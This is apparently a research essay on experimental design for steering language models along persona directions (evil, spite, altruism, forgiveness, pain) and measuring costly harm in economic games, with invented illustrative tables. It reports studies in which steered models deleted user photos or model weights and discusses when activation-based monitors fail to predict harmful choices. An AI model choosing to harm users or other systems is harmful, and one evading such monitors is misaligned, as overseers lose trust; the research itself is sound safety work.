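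If the models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the texts they wrote for those outcomes should have won more often. Those texts won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger gaps in the rankings didn't produce a reliable effect, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays.

Texts written with an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models' output without it still had room to improve. Preferred outcomes gave no improvement over the same prompt without that instruction. Outcomes did have some effect, since texts written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts that had no cause attached. That effect was clear for grant abstracts and translations but not for essays or incident reports, and it may reflect safety training.

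Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found through paired choices do not act as incentives. This is strong evidence against using preferred outcomes to motivate effort. But money burning only requires a choice, and the preference rankings predicted choices very well. Having to give up a preferred outcome could therefore deter a model from burning money, even if the model would not work harder to get that outcome. We should be cautious about assuming that the same loss would affect its behavior on a long task.

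*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives somewhat more support to self-reported preferences. Models chose between two tasks and then had to carry out the one they picked. In separate conversations, they rated their motivation for each task. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other, but the ratings did not differ significantly when its choice varied. The experiment doesn't show that the models put more effort into tasks they rated highly.

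Stated consequences can also change how willing models are to gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between a certain number of tokens and a gamble. They then told the models that the tokens would determine how many extra processor cores an AI received, how strongly developers steered it towards helpfulness, or how much money a person received. Eight models changed their choices in response to at least one of these consequences, almost always by becoming more cautious, while GPT-5.6's choices did not change. The models may have valued the consequences, or they may have treated any mention of consequences as a cue to be careful.

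Steering may also change how much the model values the outcome it gives up by burning. For example, if burning cancels a donation to a hospital, steering towards evil may make the model care less about the hospital. It would then burn more even if its wish to harm the other player was unchanged. Researchers should use morally neutral outcomes and measure the model's ranking of them again while steering.

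### A price sweep

The most direct check on any of these costs is to vary how much the model must give up to do harm, before any steering. Suppose the model and another player start with 20 points each, and the model can give up some of its own points to destroy, or "burn", 10 of the other player's. The table gives invented burning rates for two models. The last row is for a dominated option, one that loses the model points and achieves nothing.

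| Choice offered | Model that weighs cost | Model that plays a villain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 to destroy 10 | 98% | 69% |
| Pay 2 to destroy 10 | 95% | 67% |
| Pay 3 to destroy 10 | 88% | 70% |
| Pay 4 to destroy 10 | 73% | 66% |
| Pay 5 to destroy 10 | 50% | 68% |
| Pay 8 to destroy 10 | 5% | 69% |
| Pay 5 to destroy nothing | 1% | 66% |

Both models average a burn rate of about 68% over the first six rows, so an overall rate would make them look equally spiteful. But the first model has a switch point at a price of 5, where it burns half the time, so its weight on the other player's money is about −5/10 = −0.5. To find a switch point from real data, Keeling and colleagues fitted a curve in which the log-odds of a choice are *b*₀ + *b*₁*c*, where *c* is the cost, and calculated −*b*₀/*b*₁. The first model's log-odds are 5 − *c*, so its switch point is 5.

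The second model has no switch point. An extremely spiteful player might also burn at all six prices, but it would refuse to pay for nothing. The villain accepts the dominated option about as often as the other options, which suggests that it is responding to the role or the word "burn" rather than to the payoffs.

If steering later moves the first model's switch point from 5 to 7 and leaves the curve equally steep, the model accepts a higher price for the same harm. If the curve flattens instead, the model has become less sensitive to the price, possibly because it has started playing a role or because steering has damaged its coherence. A separate term for random errors, like the one Abels and colleagues use, would help here.

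Without steering, many models will never burn the other player's points, however few of their own points they must give up to do it. Their refusals don't show whether they weigh that loss, so the researcher should also vary how many points a model must give up to do something it is willing to do, such as giving the other player 10 points. If the model helps less often as that number rises, its own points have some influence on its choices.

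### Other checks before steering

Researchers who ask a model to decide who receives what should also check whether it knows if high numbers are good or bad. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used a prisoner's dilemma in which the numbers were penalties that each player should keep low. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. The researchers don't explain this, but misreading the penalties as rewards would produce it. Cooperating carries a penalty of 10 instead of 6 if the opponent defects, and 2 instead of 0 if the opponent cooperates, so a selfish player who thought these were rewards would cooperate.

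*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses the same numbers and describes 10 as the best payoff. If 10 is the best payoff, the option it calls defection is the cooperative one. Models could make the same mistake as researchers, so it is safer to state how many points each player ends up with, so that larger numbers are always better.

Next, the researcher should multiply every amount by the same number. This leaves the price of harm unchanged, so a player with a fixed weight on the other's money should choose as before. Han and colleagues multiplied their penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation varied by 8 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 64 in Grok 4.20, with the largest changes near the low end of the range. Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the selfish instruction when no penalty exceeded 1, but less when penalties were larger. A steering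 effect could reverse in the same way, so it would be sensible to use whole numbers and at least three scales.

A model must pass both this check and the price sweep. GPT-4o was rightly unaffected by the dollar value of a point, but it also barely responded to changes in payoffs that ought to matter.

Both the labels and the order of the options need to be swapped. In both prisoner's dilemma experiments, option A was always defection, so a bias toward the letter A would look like selfishness. Mikaelson and colleagues found that reversing the order moved Claude Opus 5's switch point by about 0.95 tokens, in a choice where the gamble was worth 10 tokens on average. Reversing the order had no effect on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. The researchers suspect that newer models are more stable because they calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. A model that decides whether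 to burn money by the same calculation might pass every check and never burn any, whatever its dispositions in other settings.

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the wording suggested pleasure instead of practical use. A spite test should therefore describe the same payoffs with different verbs, such as "burn", "remove" and "reduce". Jaipersaud and Creager's model refused more often when they added a fictional setting, but largely the same conflicts remained the most likely to lead to harm. Comparisons between conditions may therefore be more reliable than the burning rate under any one wording.

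The effect of the words "game" and "experiment" should be tested separately, because they could suggest to a model that nothing is at stake, that ruthless play is acceptable or that someone is watching. Keeling and colleagues told their models that they were playing a game, whereas Araujo and Uhlig's prompts described only a sum of money to divide. Running the same choice with and without such wording would show whether a model burns money only when told it is playing a game.

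### Recording the choice

The cleanest record is a forced choice between two labels, made before any explanation. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so writing a villainous speech first could make it more likely to choose burning. Steering would then affect the choice through the tone of the text, which the experiment is meant to rule out. Araujo and Uhlig asked for the rationale before the number, which was useful for studying the models' reasons but would be unsuitable here.

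Researchers with access to the model can read the probability of each label instead of sampling answers. Suppose the probability of burning is 30% when burning is option A and 10% when it is option B. The average is 20%, and the gap between them shows a preference for the letter A. In the one model they tested, Jaipersaud and Creager found that a choice read this way almost perfectly predicted the simulated tool call the model made next.

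A model forced to answer immediately can't reason first, and reasoning can change how often models punish. The researcher should also run a version in which the model reasons and then gives its choice in a fixed format. If steering changed choices by different amounts in the two versions, that would show that its effect depends on what the model writes before choosing.

Simple software should read the answer wherever possible. A second language model interpreting free text may classify a gloating answer as burning even when the player keeps its points, or miss a burn described politely. The measure of behaviour would then partly measure tone, as the trait judge does. Before using a second model this way, researchers should test it on gloating answers that do no harm and polite answers that do.

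Refusals and unclear answers need their own category. Han and colleagues counted an answer as defection if their software could not read it after three attempts. They kept such cases to 2% or less, but strong steering could produce far more. Jaipersaud and Creager instead split the rate of harm into the share of answers that reach a decision and the share of those decisions that are harmful. A burning rate of 10% could come from a model that always decides and burns one time in ten, or from one that decides only 20% of the time and burns in half of those cases.

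## Steering along and against the direction during play

Once an unsteered model responds sensibly to prices, the researcher can steer it and have it play the same games again. Steering changes the model's activity but not the game. If the model burns more as the researcher steers it towards evil, and similar steering in other directions has no such effect, then the direction probably influences the choice rather than merely correlating with it.

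### Choosing the doses

The steering formula is

*a*′ = *a* + *mv*

where *a* is the activation at the chosen layer, *v* is the persona direction and *m* is the steering coefficient. Because the length of *v* varies between studies, it helps to report the length of *mv* relative to a typical activation. If activations have a length of about 50 and *v* has a length of 5, a coefficient of 2 adds a change of length 10, or 20%.

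Coherence limits how strongly a researcher can steer the model. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including manipulation and dark personality traits. Trait scores typically rose at small coefficients, peaked and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 over all trials, compared with about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, so many steered answers had strayed from the task.

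The researcher should therefore set the coefficient range on practice prompts before the model plays any games, moving the coefficient away from zero in each direction until coherence falls below a preset limit. Sun and Zhang tried coefficients from −5 to 5 but kept most of their analysis between −3 and 3. At the extremes, the model's reasons sometimes didn't match its choices, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. They instructed the coherence judge to ignore whether an answer was correct. An answer that muddled the payoffs could therefore still score 100, so the researcher should also set a limit for comprehension.

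Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how strongly a behaviour's positive and negative examples differed and how well steering worked. Their measure ignored the spread within each set of examples, so this result doesn't rule out the measure proposed in *Signatures of Steerability*. It is still a good reason to test a range of steering strengths rather than try to predict the right one from the direction itself.

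The researcher also has to decide which tokens to steer. A model that answers with a single label computes that label from the prompt, so steering only the tokens it generates cannot change the answer. The choice can also matter in longer tasks. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports steering Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B towards acting without asking the user for help. Steering had a large effect when it covered the prompt and no detectable effect when it covered only the generated tokens. Yap attributes this to the model's unusual architecture, so other models may differ.

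Two or three steering coefficients are too few to show how behavior changes with steering strength. When Yap steered the same model towards using tools, the share of tasks in which it used no tools rose from 38% to 58% at a coefficient of 2, then fell to 26% at a coefficient of 3. A researcher who tested nothing above 2 would have concluded that the direction mostly stopped the model from working.

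Each choice should come from a new conversation, since a model that has just burned money may be more likely to do so again. With 100 samples, a burning rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so an increase to 13% could easily be chance. Seven doses, six choices, two orderings of the options and 100 samples of each combination come to 8,400 short answers per direction, which is manageable for a small model. The model should make all six choices at every dose, because a rise in burning is hard to interpret without knowing how the other choices changed.

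### Controls for each dose

Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations will alter some of its choices, so the basic control is a set of random directions with the same length as the evil direction. A single random direction could have an unusually large or small effect, so about 20 are better. If the evil direction has no special effect, the probability that it raises burning more than all 20 random directions is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

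Steering vectors of equal length can damage the model by different amounts. Yap found that at a coefficient of 3, one direction still worked while another stopped the model from using tools altogether, and the size of the change did not explain the difference. The researcher should therefore also compare directions at steering strengths that reduce comprehension by the same amount.

Steering along a selfishness direction shows whether any push towards bad character has the same effect as steering along the evil direction, and steering along fear and sadness directions shows whether unpleasant emotions also have that effect.

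A plain prompt telling the model to play a villain is also a check on the game. If even that doesn't make the model burn, the game may be unable to detect malice in this model, and a null result from steering would mean little. But prompts are hard to use in graded doses. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B to be "barely" risk-seeking and saw no change in its gambling, while "slightly" made it gamble at very poor odds. Steering changed its choices more gradually. Similarly, when Tak and colleagues tested fear in Qwen3-4B, a prompt stopped the model from gambling at all, whereas steering made it more cautious but still responsive to the size of the prize.

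Numerical questions that involve no other player show whether steering just pushes the model's answers up or down. The researcher might ask the model to divide 100 points between two accounts it owns, or to choose between two discounts. The researcher should also repeat comprehension questions about who receives what at every steering strength, because a model that understood the payoffs without steering may not understand them with it.

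The wording of the game should stay fixed throughout. Frising and Balcells (2025) found in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* that steering along personality directions reliably changed which statements Llama 3.3 70B chose to describe itself. Steering affected open-ended text much less, and extra context in the prompt could easily override it. An effect may therefore be easier to detect in forced choices, but a long set of rules could hide it.

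### Telling spite from other effects of steering

The table gives invented results for a model before steering and for five ways steering might change it. The first three rows use choices from the six-choice battery. The fourth uses a choice in which the model can pay for nothing, and the last gives the model's share of correct answers to two-option questions about the payoffs.

| Choice or question | Unsteered | More spiteful | More selfish | Confuses the two players' payoffs | Random half the time | Plays a villain |
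|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable harm | 30% | 75% | 85% | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| One-to-one harm | 2% | 35% | 1% | 2% | 26% | 70% |
| Costly help | 40% | 10% | 5% | 80% | 45% | 5% |
| Paying to destroy nothing | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 25% | 66% |
| Payoff questions correct | 98% | 97% | 98% | 15% | 74% | 97% |

The selfish model does more harm than the spiteful one when harm is profitable, but it almost never pays to cause harm. Confusing the payoffs makes a model look generous. Random choice raises one-to-one harm from 2% to 26%, and a researcher who measured only that rate could easily mistake the increase for spite. As in the price sweep, the villain stands out because it pays even when the payment destroys nothing, although it understands the payoffs.

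Real results will usually mix random and non-random choices. Suppose a steered model chooses one-to-one harm 45% of the time and pays to destroy nothing 25% of the time. If it pays for nothing only when it picks at random between the two options, about half of its choices must be random. Those random choices account for 25 of the 45 percentage points of harm. The other 20 points come from the non-random half, so the model chooses harm in about 40% of its non-random choices. This correction assumes that the model picks at random equally often in both decisions, which the comprehension questions can help to check.

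### Altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B

Sun and Zhang's experiment is the closest precedent for steering a model along a persona direction during economic games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and volunteering, and Qwen 2.5-7B answered each one under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions. Sun and Zhang computed an altruism direction from these answers at layer 20 and added it while the model played six games. GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers for altruism and extracted the decision from each.

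In the dictator game, the unsteered model gave away $15 of its $100 on average. Steered toward altruism with a coefficient of 3, it gave as much as $55, and its explanations focused on empathy and making a difference. Steering away from altruism had a weaker effect. Coefficients down to −2 made the model slightly more selfish, but with stronger negative steering its offers rose again in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. Its language did not become kinder as its offers rose, and at −3 it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer in the dictator game, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

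Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not lie directly opposite altruism in the model's activations. Random choice could also explain the reversal. Answers picked at random between $0 and $100 average $50, so if strong steering made 20% of the answers random, the average gift would rise from $15 to 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 50 = $22. Some of the rise to $55 could have the same cause, though the talk of empathy suggests that not all of it does. Testing random directions of equal length would have helped settle this, but Sun and Zhang did not do so. In the ultimatum game, another possible explanation is that a selfish player offers more to avoid a refusal.

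Steering also raised the model's altruism rating more than its payment in the Apology Game, where the model has already caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. As the coefficient went from 0 to 5, the rating tripled while the payment rose by only 50%. This suggests that steering changed the model's language more than its behaviour. However, a payment capped at $100 cannot triple if it starts above about $33, and a coefficient of 5 is outside the range in which Sun and Zhang trusted the model's output to be coherent.

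The results for forgiveness are harder to explain away because ratings and choices moved in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang tested a forgiveness direction on eight scenarios, in most of which another player had behaved badly. Steering towards forgiveness raised the forgiveness rating in every game, but the model's decisions became less forgiving in the trust games, the costly punishment game and the choice of partner.

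In the trust games, the model could send money to a partner who had previously returned nothing. At high steering coefficients, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it more often expressed sympathy for the partner's difficulties or mentioned a chance of profit. Sending less money does not necessarily show a lack of forgiveness, since someone can forgive a partner and still be careful with money.

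That defence doesn't work for the punishment game. Each player had received $25 from a pool they were meant to share equally, and the other player then took an extra $15. The model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15, changing the payoffs from $25 and $40 to $20 and $25. A forgiving player should be less willing to do this, yet steering towards forgiveness made the model's choices less forgiving. If Sun and Zhang had relied on the ratings, they would have concluded that the direction worked in this game.

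The same game would be useful for testing a vindictiveness direction, but it would need further conditions to identify revenge. The punisher pays $5 to destroy $15, or about 33 cents per dollar destroyed, which cuts the other player's lead from $15 to $5. A player who dislikes being behind would punish if its envy weight were above 5/(15 − 5) = 0.5, whether or not it felt wronged. Negative steering with Sun and Zhang's direction doesn't test revenge either, because the direction's unforgiving side represents accountability and caution.

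They also built separate directions for the model's predictions about other players. These changed those predictions more than the directions for its own behaviour did. An evil direction might likewise make a model predict attacks from others, which is another reason to prefer one-sided games. Where both players can do harm, the researcher can ask the steered model, in a separate conversation, to predict what the other player will do.

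### Features that move choices across games

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* started from choices instead of written answers to dilemmas. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divide $100 with another player under two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49.1% under the generous prompt, 22.1% under the selfish one and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

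They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 2,048 features whose activity differed most consistently between the two prompts, and sorted some of them by the kind of task in which they were active. To test whether these features affected the choice, they ran the model under one prompt while replacing the features' values with those recorded under the other. Under the generous prompt, replacing features associated with multi-step reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing features associated with quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the same size from the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6.

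The researchers also grouped features by the words they made the model more likely to write. Features linked to strategy, with words such as "zero", "split" and "equal", substantially changed how much the model gave. Features linked to sentiment, with words such as "hate", "sad" and "fun", had little effect. This suggests that a direction dominated by hateful language could have little effect on choices in a study of spite. But "zero" and "half" are also possible answers when the model is asked how much to give, so some strategy features may have changed the number directly, without affecting any preference about the other player.

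Next, the researchers combined 655 of the features into a steering direction and applied it, without either persona word, in games that had not been used to find it. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game moved the same way. A study of spite should look for the same kind of carryover to new games.

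As a control, the researchers gave the steered model three arithmetic puzzles, including the one about the price of a bat and a ball. Its answers hardly changed, which suggests that steering had not disrupted numerical answers in general. However, because each puzzle has one correct answer, the model may have given its answers too high a probability for steering to change them. A question with no correct answer would be a more sensitive test.

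In all of these games, the generous or fair response was a larger number, so a direction that favoured larger sums of money would produce the same pattern. Asking the model how much to keep, instead of how much to give, would separate the two explanations. A money-burning study should do the same by asking some models how many points to destroy and others how many to leave.

These results also cast doubt on how general Sun and Zhang's asymmetry is. Their model started at $15 out of $100 in the dictator game, so it could give at most $15 less but up to $85 more. Llama started at 46.4%, already close to what it gave under the generous prompt, so most of its room for change was on the selfish side. In the trust game, steering towards generosity raised investment by 26.8 percentage points and steering towards selfishness lowered it by 13.6, so the generous effect was larger in percentage points.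 The selfish effect was larger when measured by the ratio of money sent to money kept, which generous steering multiplied by about 3.9 and selfish steering divided by about 6.8. Part of the apparent asymmetry therefore depends on where the model starts and how we measure the change, but neither explains why Qwen's offers rose under strong negative steering.

### A direction taken from a trading problem

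In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve Board working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) took a direction from prompts about currency trading. In these prompts, a trader decides how large a discount to offer a buyer, and gets the full price if the buyer refuses. The task doesn't look like a dictator game, but the best financial decision in both is to offer nothing. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt, one describing the model as a rationally optimising agent and the other describing it as fair and equitable.

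The researchers added the resulting direction to four models, taking about 100 samples at each coefficient. It had only a slight effect in the trading problem, where the models already offered close to nothing. In the ordinary dictator game, it moved offers considerably, towards nothing at one end of the coefficient range and towards an even split at the other. Gemma 3 gave nothing in the dictator game without steering, and only extreme coefficients moved it towards an even split. An evil direction might need similarly extreme coefficients to make a model burn money if it never does so unsteered, and random choice would then be a serious alternative explanation for the burning.

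Finding the direction with stories unlike the test game reduces how much of the result shared vocabulary can explain. For example, the direction could come from accounts of office feuds, while the test involves points and payoffs. The direction might still be linked to words such as "fair" and "rational", which appear in many discussions of economic games.

Cook and colleagues also estimated inequality aversion in several unsteered models, using a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula. For Mistral Small 3.2, the weight on being ahead was about 2.3 and the weight on being behind was about 1.7, while the comparison figures for people were both below 0.5. They conclude that most of the models show stronger inequality aversion than people do.

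The dictator game cannot support such precise estimates without strong assumptions. A dictator who gives away a share *p* of the money, up to half, values the outcome at (1 − *p*) − *g*(1 − 2*p*), where *g* is the weight on being ahead. Raising *p* by one percentage point costs the dictator 0.01 and narrows the gap by 0.02, so the dictator prefers an even split whenever *g* is above 0.5. Weights of 0.6 and 2.3 therefore lead to the same best choice. The weight on being behind is even harder to estimate, because a dictator is behind only after giving away more than half. The exact estimates depend on how the researchers modelled random variation around the best choice.

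Fitting such a model again at each dose would still be worthwhile, as long as the choices include harming the other player at several prices. It could show whether steering changed the weight on the other player's money or only made the choices more erratic. Cook and colleagues fitted their weights only to the choices of unsteered models, so their results don't show which effect steering with their own direction has.

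### When steering changes the wrong trait

A direction can change choices without representing the trait it is named after. Yap built directions for five traits, including persistence and willingness to take risks, and tested each one on measures of all five. None had its largest effect on its own trait alone. All five mainly seemed to make the model act independently instead of asking the user, even though the directions were almost at right angles to one another. Evil and selfishness directions with a small cosine between them could therefore still affect the same choices.

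But Yap's measure of independence gave the model the highest score whenever it didn't ask the user for help, even if it did nothing at all. The persistence and risk directions had the largest effects on this measure and were also the two that mostly suppressed activity, so some of the apparent independence was probably inactivity. This is another reason to count refusals separately from decisions not to burn.

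Yap's risk direction also shows that a direction can distinguish examples of a trait without controlling the related behaviour. It predicted whether a prompt called for bold or cautious conduct about as accurately as the tool-use direction predicted its own trait. Steering with the tool-use direction greatly increased web searches, but steering with the risk direction did not make the model act more boldly at any coefficient.

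Another problem is that researchers disagree about what refusals in the ultimatum game mean. In one study, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards generosity raised the smallest offer it would accept, which the researchers treated as a move towards fairness. Fan and colleagues instead counted accepting an offer as altruistic and refusing one as the opposite. They fitted a direction to Llama-3.3-70B's acceptances and refusals, then used it to move the threshold at which the model accepted half the time towards targets ranging from 30 to 60 tokens out of 100.

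With the earlier formula *x* + *wy*, a player refuses an offer of *n* tokens if *w* is below −*n*/(100 − *n*). Refusing 30 tokens requires a *w* below −0.43, and refusing an even split requires one below −1. A threshold of 60 corresponds to a *w* of −1.5, so steering that produced this threshold would make the model look as spiteful as the most malicious player in the six-choice battery.

However, whether the unsteered model accepted depended largely on the size of the offer, so the direction may simply have represented offer size. Steering along it could then have made the model treat an offer of 50 as a much smaller one. Concern for fairness could also explain refusing low offers, though not refusing an even split. In the theoretical model in *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a player refuses positive offers only if it has some spite, but among players with little spite, the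 more moral ones refuse more. An increase in refusals after steering towards vindictiveness would therefore need support from money burning, where the other player has made no offer to object to.

### The nearest test of malicious steering

No published experiment appears to have steered a model towards evil, sadism or vindictiveness and then tested whether it would give up money to harm another player. Tak and colleagues obtained harsher punishments by steering towards anger, but these punishments cost the model nothing. Steering towards sadness or disgust did increase costly refusals. Berg and Lulla measured retaliation only with ratings.

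*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which steered models towards pain, is the closest match for harmful choices. It built the direction by comparing sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, anger, bad news, harmless bodily sensations and neutral events. The painful situations included physical injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure.

They then had steered Qwen 2.5 models choose between buttons, some of which deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Steered models and models fine-tuned for the experiment chose these harmful options in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% for unsteered models. The steered and fine-tuned models did so even when they gained nothing from it. When the steered 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94%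 of the time.

Random damage to the model probably doesn't explain the harmful choices. The controls, random directions and a fear direction of the same length, led to far fewer of them than the pain direction did, and the 32-billion-parameter model answered factual questions as accurately with steering (69%) as without it (68.5%). A sadness direction also led to harmful choices when the alternative was a switch that did nothing, but when the alternative was a harmless action, it did so much less often than the pain direction.

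Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupted the model's avoidance of harm more than it made the model seek relief. Disruption alone doesn't explain the 94%, because a model that had only stopped avoiding harm should choose each deletion about half the time, unless another difference between the options affected its choice. The steered model seems to have preferred the harmful deletion.

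Spite is not a good explanation either, because the models also chose to delete their own weights. Steering made them write about worthlessness and moral failure, so they may have been acting out despair or a belief that they were bad. They also did not have to give up anything for each unit of harm. A price sweep and one-to-one harm would show how much of this behaviour remains when the models have to pay for it. Any study of evil also needs a pain direction as a control, because in this experiment a direction defined without reference to malice produced more harmful choices than most researchers would expect from an evil one.

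### Steering against malice

If an evil direction represents a disposition to harm, subtracting it should reduce harm. An ordinary model that never burns money cannot show this reduction. If it burns in none of 200 trials, its true rate is probably below 1.5%, and steering cannot lower that rate noticeably. Measuring the probability of the "burn" label might reveal a fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, but that would have little practical importance.

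The researcher should therefore start with a model that already burns the other player's money, which is easiest to get with a malicious prompt. In the replacement experiment in the dictator game, the researchers likewise used a prompt to make the model selfish before testing whether generous feature values raised its giving. Fine-tuning takes more work, but it avoids putting an instruction in the prompt that steering would have to counteract.

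When the model is prompted to play a villain, steering might reduce burning only because it makes the model ignore the prompt. Researchers can test for this with a second character. Suppose the villain prompt produces one-to-one harm in 80% of trials, and subtracting the evil direction lowers this to 10%. Suppose also that a prompt to play a miser makes the model keep all its money in 90% of dictator games. Subtracting the same direction should leave the miser's rate fairly high. If the rate falls to the model's usual level, steering has probably made the model less likely to follow character prompts in general. Random directions should have little effect on either character.

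The main danger with a fine-tuned model is that its training text resembles the text used to extract the direction. Subtracting the direction might then remove a style the texts share, along with the behaviour attached to that style. It would be better to fine-tune the model on harmful choices described in neutral language and extract the direction from different text. Fine-tuning may also change how the model represents evil, so the researcher should check that the direction still works on text in the new model.

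Steering against the direction should reduce burning but leave the model able to enforce fairness. The researcher can check this with the 60 trials of the bystander game used by Liu and colleagues, by seeing whether steering reduces punishment everywhere or mainly where the division was fair. Punishment of innocent players should fall, while punishment of deliberate theft should stay close to its level before the model was made malicious.

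The model should also protect itself. One test lets it pay 2 points for a lock that prevents theft but doesn't otherwise harm the thief. A model that has lost only its malice should still buy the lock when theft is likely. Sun and Zhang's partner game offers another test. One possible partner had returned a fair share of the money in 8 of 10 earlier games, and the other had done so in only 2. Choosing the second partner would suggest that steering had made the model careless or gullible.

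The dose matters as much here as it does when steering towards evil. A small negative coefficient might cancel the added malice, while a larger one could push the model well past its ordinary state and suppress any willingness to impose a loss. It could also increase harm, as in Berg and Lulla's work, where negative steering doubled the model's endorsement of harm that achieved little. The researcher should choose the smallest dose that brings one-to-one harm back to the ordinary model's level, then test that dose on punishment and self-protection games that were not used to choose it.

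## Testing whether projection predicts choices as well as it predicts text

Steering tests whether pushing a model along a direction changes its choices. A developer who only monitors a model needs the projection to predict harmful choices during ordinary use. Researchers should test these two properties separately, because a direction can have either one without the other.

### Why reading and steering can come apart

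Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished open from settled outcomes but that they could not use to control the model's choices. They were studying an effect from behavioural economics in which people tend to take more risks after a loss that is still on paper and fewer after a loss they have settled. They extracted the direction using 756 pairs of prompts that described an outcome as either open or settled. It separated the two kinds of prompt in new scenarios, including some that a different model had written. They then steered along it while the model chose wagers between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength, and steering the opposite way did not reverse the small average increase.

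Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a mathematical reason to expect such cases. The usual persona direction, *v*, is the difference between two average activations, and it ignores how much activations vary within each set of answers. A better direction for telling the two sets apart gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within a set:

*w* = Σ⁻¹*v*

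Here Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within the sets. Suppose *v* is (3, 3), and the two entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 9. Then *w* is (3, 1/3), which gives the noisy second entry little weight. The two averages are 3.2 standard deviations apart along *w* but only 1.9 apart along *v*, so *w* is better for reading. Steering along *w*, however, mostly changes the first entry, even though malicious and ordinary answers differ equally, on average, in both.

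Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between these two extremes for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Steering worked best closer to *v* than reading did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A persona direction may therefore steer well and still be a mediocre detector. If it predicts money burning poorly, the researcher should try the adjusted direction before concluding that the activations contain no useful information. (With fewer answers than entries, Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant to its diagonal.)

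A direction can also steer choices without predicting them. Suppose a model's projection onto the evil direction is nearly the same in every ordinary conversation. Steering could push the projection far outside that range and make the model burn another player's money. But the small natural differences between conversations might not predict the unsteered model's choices, because the price of harming the other player or the wording of the rules determines them.

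### When to read the projection

Sun and Zhang averaged the projection over all the tokens in each answer in their games. They collected 50 answers per game under each of eleven prompt conditions, and prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the projection and the judge's altruism rating. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the projection summarises the model's activations while it wrote the same words that the judge scored. The decision may be a single number in a long answer, in which case it contributes little to the average. A comparison based on such projections would therefore be biased towards finding that they predict text better than choices.

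To avoid this, the researcher can read the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and use that reading to predict both outcomes. Each game then needs two versions with the same description. The first ends by asking the model to choose between two labels, and the second ends by asking it to write a message to the other player, which the trait judge scores.

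Models often represent an upcoming choice this early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on activations to predict whether two reasoning models would call a software tool. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with a tool call scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Chance is 0.5. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the AUC was above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks. It dropped early in the reasoning and recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The early and late predictions agreed on more than 80% of decisions, so reasoning probably changed some of them.

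An early reading may predict the choice only because the prompt makes it easy to guess, so accuracy alone does not prove that the model has already decided. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested this with a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt, and reports that activations beat it only modestly before the model reasoned and by much more afterwards. A study of spite needs the same baseline, because the evil projection adds nothing if the words of the prompt predict burning equally well. For a reasoning model, the researcher can take a second reading just before the choice, but the classifier should then see the reasoning too.

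The projection onto an evil direction could rise whenever a game's rules contain the word "destroy". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in detectors of harmful intent, which responded to individual keywords and misclassified talk about strategy within a game as a real wish to do harm. Some games should therefore use such words harmlessly, for example by letting players destroy their own worthless tokens.

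Measuring the projection at the end of the prompt also limits what it can predict. A model computes essentially the same activation each time it reads the same prompt. If it burns money in 30 of 100 runs, those runs differ from the other 70 because of random sampling after the measurement. The projection can therefore predict only the probability of burning, which the researcher can get from the probability the model assigns to the "burn" label, averaged over both orders of the options.

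### Where the differences between cases come from

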